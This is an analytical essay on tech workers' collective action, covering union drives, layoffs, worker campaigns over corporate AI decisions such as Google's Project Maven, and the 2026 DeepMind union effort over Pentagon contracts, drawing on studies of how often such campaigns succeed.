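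Most interviewees were full-time employees of tech companies, and the researchers recruited them partly through the Tech Workers Coalition and a labor conference. Three of the four researchers had been heavily involved in union campaigns. The researchers deliberately left out some results that employers might use against unions, so the published list of obstacles is incomplete.

Employers in other workplaces use similar methods. Reiber, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surveillance, Spacing, Screaming and Scabbing*, reviewed 142 documents on union drives at Amazon, Starbucks and Boston University. The four words in the title stand for monitoring workers, keeping them apart, flooding them with anti-union messages and replacing the labor of strikers, all with the help of digital technology. The researchers found all four tactics at all three employers. Surveillance was the most common, with 33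 instances, 16 of them at Amazon. But the researchers did not search for the employers' accounts, and they chose cases where reporters had already described such technology. Their findings therefore show which methods exist, but provide little evidence of how many companies use them.

### Whether layoffs silence workers or push them toward unions

Organizers who know the movement well think it shrank. Clarissa Redwine, who helped unionize Kickstarter and later joined the drive at Twitter, told Jacobin that there had been far less organizing since about 2022, and that the lowest point was perhaps in 2024 and early 2025. Collective Action in Tech's *Against Tech Oligarchy*, which announces Redwine and Tan's book about the movement, says the movement has "fallen into a state of crisis". This judgment is more credible because committed organizers have little reason to exaggerate their own failure.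 But no yearly count supports it, and they may not hear about every secret drive.

Attitudes moved the other way. In August 2024, 67% of 1,900 tech employees surveyed by Blind, an anonymous workplace forum, said they would be likely to join a union, according to LeadDev. People who use such a forum may be unhappier than their colleagues, and saying you would join a union takes less commitment than joining one. But Redwine has also seen attitudes change since the late 2010s, when organizers often had to persuade tech employees that they were workers at all. Organizers now rarely have to do that.

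Workers have also acted on these views, often in ways that limit the risk. After Amazon laid off 14,000 people in the fall of 2025, about 1,200 employees signed an open letter that asked for a say in layoffs resulting from AI and criticized the company over its climate goals. They publicly gave only their job titles. More than half had not been involved with the group behind the letter before October. Tech Policy Press' *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley’s AI Push* reports that in April 2026 over 600 former Oracle employees signed a letter asking for more severance pay and longer health coverage. They could not lose their jobs for signing because Oracle had already laid them off.

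Layoffs therefore seem to make workers more interested in unions but less willing to take the risks of forming one. Redwine told Scheiber that workers were more interested in collective action "but they're also more precarious, more afraid." Sum and colleagues found both effects in their interviews. At one company, an existing union used its bargaining power to win better severance for members who lost their jobs. At another, repeated layoffs made people afraid that organizing would put their names on the next list. Organizers starting a new union during layoffs have to recruit people when they are most afraid.

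Even an established union gives limited protection. Kickstarter's staff struck for 42 days in the fall of 2025 and won a new minimum-salary formula and protection for their four-day workweek. In February 2026 the company fired four union members and forced several others out of the group the union represents, according to OPEIU Local 153's *Kickstarter Terminates Union Leaders in Retaliation for Recent Strike Victory*. Kickstarter called the changes a "restructure", according to Columbia News Service's *Kickstarter Employees Fired In Retaliation for Strike, Union Says*. The union has filed grievances for two of the workers.

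The employer's response may matter as much as the layoffs. Microsoft signed an agreement in June 2022 not to interfere with union drives at Activision Blizzard, which it was buying. Unions later spread from low-paid testers to designers and engineers at Microsoft's game studios, even though the game industry was laying off staff and Microsoft cut 3% of its global workforce in May 2025. Game workers had long complained about punishing hours, so the agreement doesn't fully explain the spread. Microsoft tolerated these unions but fired employees who protested against its military contracts.

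## What the evidence says about workers' power over AI decisions

The archive cannot show how often tech workers win. Each entry records an action around the time it happened, and the employer may respond months later. Boag and colleagues add that an entry can't show how much one action contributed to a longer campaign, and that companies can later reverse their concessions. A year may even have many entries because employers ignored their workers, who then kept protesting.

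A change that follows a protest may also have other causes. In June 2020, about 250 Microsoft employees emailed the company asking it to cancel its contract with the Seattle police. Microsoft ignored that demand but soon suspended sales of its facial recognition software. Amazon and IBM also restricted theirs amid nationwide protests against police violence, so the employees' email was at most one of several causes.

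### How a disagreement about AI becomes a protest

In their handbook chapter, Nedzhvetskaya and Tan studied the 25 actions in the archive that directly involved AI, from 2013 to 2020. They describe three steps in how a workplace handles harm from an AI system. First, someone identifies the harm, usually a worker doing ordinary tasks or an AI ethicist (a specialist who studies such systems for possible harm). Then management decides whether to accept that it is a harm and what rules apply. Finally, there is a response, which may be a change to the product or, if workers reject management's decision, whistleblowing or collective action.

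Uber drivers in Britain went through all three steps. They identified a harm when the company's algorithm fired them, but Uber did not accept that the firings were harmful. In 2020 drivers took Uber to court in the Netherlands, citing more than 1,000 such firings, some of them two years old.

Management decides whether to act on workers' complaints, and it has a financial reason to reject complaints about profitable products. Ten of the 25 actions opposed specific corporate contracts. Ethicists have little protection when management overrides their judgment, and they have only the same options as any other employee. Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google after she submitted a paper criticizing the kind of language model that the company's search business relies on.

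Workers gave three grounds for having a say. Some were subject to the system themselves, like Chinese food couriers whose apps sent them against traffic on one-way streets. Others said they should have control over what they make, as when Microsoft employees asked the company not to bid for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud computing contract. Workers also argued that they knew a system well enough to see dangers others would miss. For example, in 1986, before the period studied, computer scientists wrote to President Reagan to warn that the software for his "Star Wars" missile defense would be too error-prone.

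The chapter divides AI workers into "designers", who build or apply AI systems, and "trainers", who supply data, fill gaps in the system or work under its control. Content moderators and couriers are trainers. The table shows how many of the actions listed in the chapter used each ground. Some actions used more than one.

| Who took part | Actions | Subject to the system | Control over what they make | Close knowledge |
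|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainers, alone or with designers | 10 | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Designers and ethicists only | 15 | 1 | 13 | 4 |

The exception among designers was the Microsoft email about the Seattle police. Its signers had seen the police's treatment of protesters or suffered it themselves. Trainers claimed control over their product in only two actions, both taken with designers. This division resembles the one between labor and ethics demands across the archive. The chapter describes the arguments workers made but does not test which ones persuaded employers.

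### Campaigns that succeeded

Boag and colleagues split the archive's ethics entries up to the end of 2021 into 150 actions and matched these to the scholar Gene Sharp's list of 198 methods of nonviolent action. At least one researcher coded each action, and the group discussed doubtful cases. Letters and petitions made up 73 of the 150. Public assemblies (13), protest strikes (11) and new institutions such as unions (9) were much less common.

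The researchers also described three campaigns that they judged successful. One opposed a registry of Muslims, which Donald Trump had supported as a presidential candidate. In December 2016 tech workers launched a pledge not to help build databases that target people by religion or national origin, and 2,843 signed it. Twitter had been the only large tech company to oppose a registry publicly, but Facebook, Apple, Google, Microsoft and others then did too. Each company's statement made it easier for the next company to speak out. The Trump administration did not pursue the registry, although nobody knows whether it would have done so without the pledge. The companies also gave up little by refusing, since nobody had yet hired them to build one.

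In another campaign, some 500 Amazon employees asked the company in June 2018 to stop selling facial recognition technology to the police. Amazon did so two years later, at first for one year and then indefinitely. The employees were one group among several. Academics had found that such software performed worse on women and people with darker skin, civil rights groups had campaigned against it, and tens of millions of people had marched after the police murder of George Floyd. Boag and colleagues think the earlier work mattered because it gave companies a ready-made solution when the pressure came.

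Their third success, the campaign against Project Maven at Google, is the best case for studying how such a win happens and how long it lasts.

To explain why some campaigns win, Boag and colleagues use a rule from the labor organizer Jane McAlevey: the more an employer would lose by meeting a demand, the more power workers need. In 2019, hundreds of employees at GitHub, which Microsoft owns, asked it to cancel a contract with the immigration agency ICE. More than 700 outside developers supported them, but that was few compared with GitHub's tens of millions of users, and GitHub kept the contract. In 2017 and 2018, some campaigns had won with 1% to 3% of a company's staff. Employers at the time feared losing recruits to rivals, but they later learned they could wait out a letter and a few weeks of bad press.

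This fits the doubts that Collective Action in Tech expressed about open letters. Three chosen successes do not contradict those doubts, because they do not show the usual result. Neither source gives a success rate. To calculate one, researchers would have to follow every letter to its outcome and decide how to score partial wins. For example, after a courier for the delivery company Caviar died at work in 2018, colleagues demanded funeral costs, employee status and $20 an hour. The next month Caviar began to offer accident insurance.

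### When employers fix harms to workers

Nedzhvetskaya and Tan (2024) recorded outcomes in *No Simple Fix*, but they used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures of AI systems, rather than CAIT's archive. From the database's 577 incidents, they selected 71 in which workers were harmed by AI used by their employer or by a platform they relied on for income. They counted an incident as fixed if the employer corrected the system, stopped using it or compensated the workers, and assumed there was no fix if they found no evidence of one.

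They analyzed the incidents with qualitative comparative analysis, a method for finding which combinations of conditions go with an outcome when there are too few cases for a regression. The researchers first answered yes or no to three questions about each incident:

- Did the workers have expertise relevant to the harm?
- Did they have labor market power, such as scarce skills or a licensed profession?
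- Did they respond, by complaining internally, going to the press, suing or protesting?

Three such yes-or-no questions give eight possible combinations of answers. The method compares how often employers fixed the harm in each combination, then simplifies the result. For example, if employers often fixed the harm when workers had labor market power and responded, whether or not those workers had expertise, the simplified description leaves out expertise.

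In incidents involving algorithmic management, in which software directs or evaluates people's work, employers fixed the harm in 6 of 7 cases (86%) when workers had labor market power and responded. In one, schoolteachers in Houston sued over the evaluations used to dismiss them. In another, medical residents at Stanford wrote an open letter after an algorithm assigned them only 7 of 5,000 doses of Covid-19 vaccine. With only seven incidents, one more failure would have lowered the rate to 71%.

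The other groups in the data are no larger. Among workers without relevant expertise, employers fixed 7 of 9 algorithmic management harms after legal action and 2 of 3 after collective action. (The paper's text gives 86% for legal action, but its results table gives 78%, which matches 7 of 9.) Only about five of the 71 incidents involved collective action. Internal complaints from workers with both expertise and labor market power always led to a fix, but the researchers warn that unsuccessful internal complaints rarely become public.

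Employers sometimes fixed problems without pressure from workers. In seven incidents, an algorithm did a person's job badly, and the affected workers had expertise and labor market power but did not respond. Employers still fixed the problem in five of them. Many of these mistakes were visible to the public, so management had its own reason to act.

The paper is also inconsistent about how often employers fixed harms overall. One table lists 26% of incidents as fixed. But the paper also gives each combination's "coverage", meaning its share of all fixed incidents. The six fixed incidents described above have a coverage of 18.2%, which implies a total of about 33 fixed incidents (6 ÷ 0.182), or 46% of the 71. The paper also gives fix rates of 43%, 47% and 54% for the three main types of harm, and only three incidents fall outside those types, so the overall rate cannot be as low as 26%. The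 higher figure is more likely, and it makes the 86% less remarkable.

Most of the workers were challenging an AI tool that an employer or platform used on them, and very few had built the AI that harmed them. Correcting such a tool usually costs less than giving up a government contract. The results are therefore better evidence of what teachers and couriers can achieve than of what engineers at an AI company can.

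### Project Maven and its aftermath

Google had a $9 million contract for Project Maven to build software that would interpret images from military drones. Many people saw the work as a trial run for JEDI, a contract worth $10 billion. In the spring of 2018, about 4,000 employees signed a petition asking Google to cancel the Maven contract and promise that neither it nor its contractors would ever build technology for war.

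Google's executives debated some of the employees who wrote the petition in front of staff that April, but employees remained dissatisfied. Nine influential engineers then refused to build an "air gap", which would physically separate machines that hold government data from all others. Google needed it to compete with Amazon and Microsoft for secure military contracts.

In June 2018 Google announced that it would not renew the contract the following year. A week later it published a set of AI principles that ruled out weapons and other technology designed mainly to injure people. Employees won much of what they wanted, although Google did not cancel the contract early and its promise was narrower than the one they had petitioned for.

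It is hard to say which tactic mattered most. The petition brought bad publicity, while the nine engineers put Google's chances of winning much larger contracts at risk. But Boag and colleagues cite reporting that the air gap was not technically difficult, so Google could easily have found other engineers to build it. They think the company was reluctant to alienate the nine because their colleagues respected them, which would mean that their influence inside Google mattered more than their skills.

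Google dropped its written promise in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. The principles were company policy, so management could change them without workers' consent. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan warned in their chapter that formal principles don't solve the problem of a company overseeing itself. The campaign ended Google's part in one project and probably delayed others, but workers gained nothing they could enforce.

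### Google and DeepMind in 2026

In April 2026, more than 600 Google employees signed a letter against classified work for the Pentagon, about a seventh as many as had signed the Maven petition. Fear of punishment may partly explain the drop, since Google had fired dozens of protesters in 2024. But ABC7 San Francisco reported that 4,500 employees signed the petition for layoff protections that July, so a large number were still willing to sign a demand about their own jobs.

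The letter did not stop the work, and Google announced a classified AI contract with the Pentagon the same month. The contract allows the AI to be used for any lawful government purpose, according to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of BBC reporting. It also provides that the AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who resigned from Google DeepMind, the company's main AI lab, told the BBC that Google seemed to have no power to veto particular uses. Google replied that it reviews such contracts under its AI principles and has safe channels for employees' concerns.

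Private persuasion also failed. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes trying to stop the deal from inside, including through a lunch with Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and a direct message to the chief executive. Turner says senior managers insisted that Google wouldn't give in to the Pentagon, and that nobody evaluated the alternative framework Turner had proposed. This is one side's account, but it suggests that access to senior people did not give a researcher much influence.

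DeepMind's staff in London then sought formal power. In May, two unions, Unite and the Communication Workers Union, asked Google to recognize them as representing about 1,000 employees (Fortune, 2026). Staff wanted the company to restore its ban on AI weapons and mass surveillance tools, set up independent ethics oversight and let people refuse projects on moral grounds, according to Particle.news' *Google DeepMind Staff in London Launch Union Drive Over Military AI Deals*. These demands would turn the promises Google made in 2018, and later dropped, into rules that management could not abandon on its own.

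Google declined to recognize the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). On 1 December the vote on recognition had not yet taken place, and the office had grown to 1,200 people, according to Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026). Organizers need more votes for the union than against it, and they hope over half the staff will vote.

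Winning the vote may not give DeepMind staff a say over military contracts. DeepMind's lawyers argue that the union could bargain only over matters such as holiday pay and hours, not over which projects employees work on. If the lawyers are right, staff could still press the ethical demands that led them to form the union, but Google would not have to negotiate over them.

Unions elsewhere have won rules on AI. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan cite the American screenwriters who struck in 2023 and won limits on studios' use of AI to write or edit scripts. But those limits protected the writers' own work and credit, and the writers already had a union that could call a strike.

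Some DeepMind employees left instead. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned in October over Google's military work with the United States and Israel. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she had used sick leave and holiday to stop working the day after Google announced the Pentagon deal. A Google director had also quit in June over the military contracts, according to Collins (2026) in *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*.

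The one practical effect of Liguori's resignation seems to have been to draw attention to a clause in DeepMind's employment contracts that bars staff for life from criticizing the company. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, reported growing frustration among London staff over such restrictions in November. By December the company was looking to amend the clause, even for existing contracts, according to Steinhorn. But the union drive also lost a supporter when Liguori resigned.

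### Whether scarce expertise gives AI staff leverage

Workers have leverage when they can make an employer change a decision it would otherwise have kept. The argument that AI researchers have leverage is that they are hard to replace. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind's managers worry so much about losing people that the lab has had no layoffs in years. The technology also changes so quickly that a new hire may finish training on a model just as another replaces it. Steinhorn's article is sympathetic to the union and relies mainly on its supporters, but fierce competition for AI researchers does give employers a good reason to avoid angering them.

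Google signed the Pentagon contract despite this competition. The company's apparent willingness to change the lifetime ban on criticism suggests that scarce skills help most with demands that are easy to grant. Letting researchers criticize the company is easier than turning down the Pentagon. McAlevey's rule about demands that are hard to grant would predict the same result, though one lab over a few months is thin evidence for it.

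Researchers may also become easier to replace. DeepMind employees told Steinhorn that they should unionize now, before companies claim that automation can do their jobs. Even workers who are hard to replace can be afraid. Liguori told the BBC that people at Google feared retaliation and felt watched, although Google says its policies forbid retaliation. A researcher with other job offers risks less by speaking out than a content moderator does, but may find it easier to leave than to stay and organize.

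Some of the unions' progress has not depended on scarcity. After a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces, Google agreed in November to let Prospect, another British union, recruit in its UK offices (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*). The law helps office staff with ordinary skills as much as AI researchers.

Workers at one company can achieve less when its customer has other suppliers. *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the Pentagon named eight companies in its 1 May agreements on AI for classified networks, including Google, OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft. If Google's staff had made the company withdraw, the Pentagon could have turned to the others. Employees who only want their own work kept out of war would still have succeeded, but those who want to change how armies use AI need allies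 at several companies. The campaigns against the Muslim registry and police facial recognition had such allies.

A strike would be the strongest test of researchers' leverage. Liguori told Steinhorn that AI companies could not withstand one because their models need constant maintenance, but also said that staff were not close to striking. Boag and colleagues are more cautious about the leverage of software engineers in general. When couriers stop work, deliveries stop, but when software engineers do, the software usually keeps running and their employer falls behind its competitors only gradually. An AI company in a close race might feel that loss within weeks. Boag and colleagues found no strike by a majority of a company's workers in the archive, so it can't settle how much leverage a strike would give researchers.
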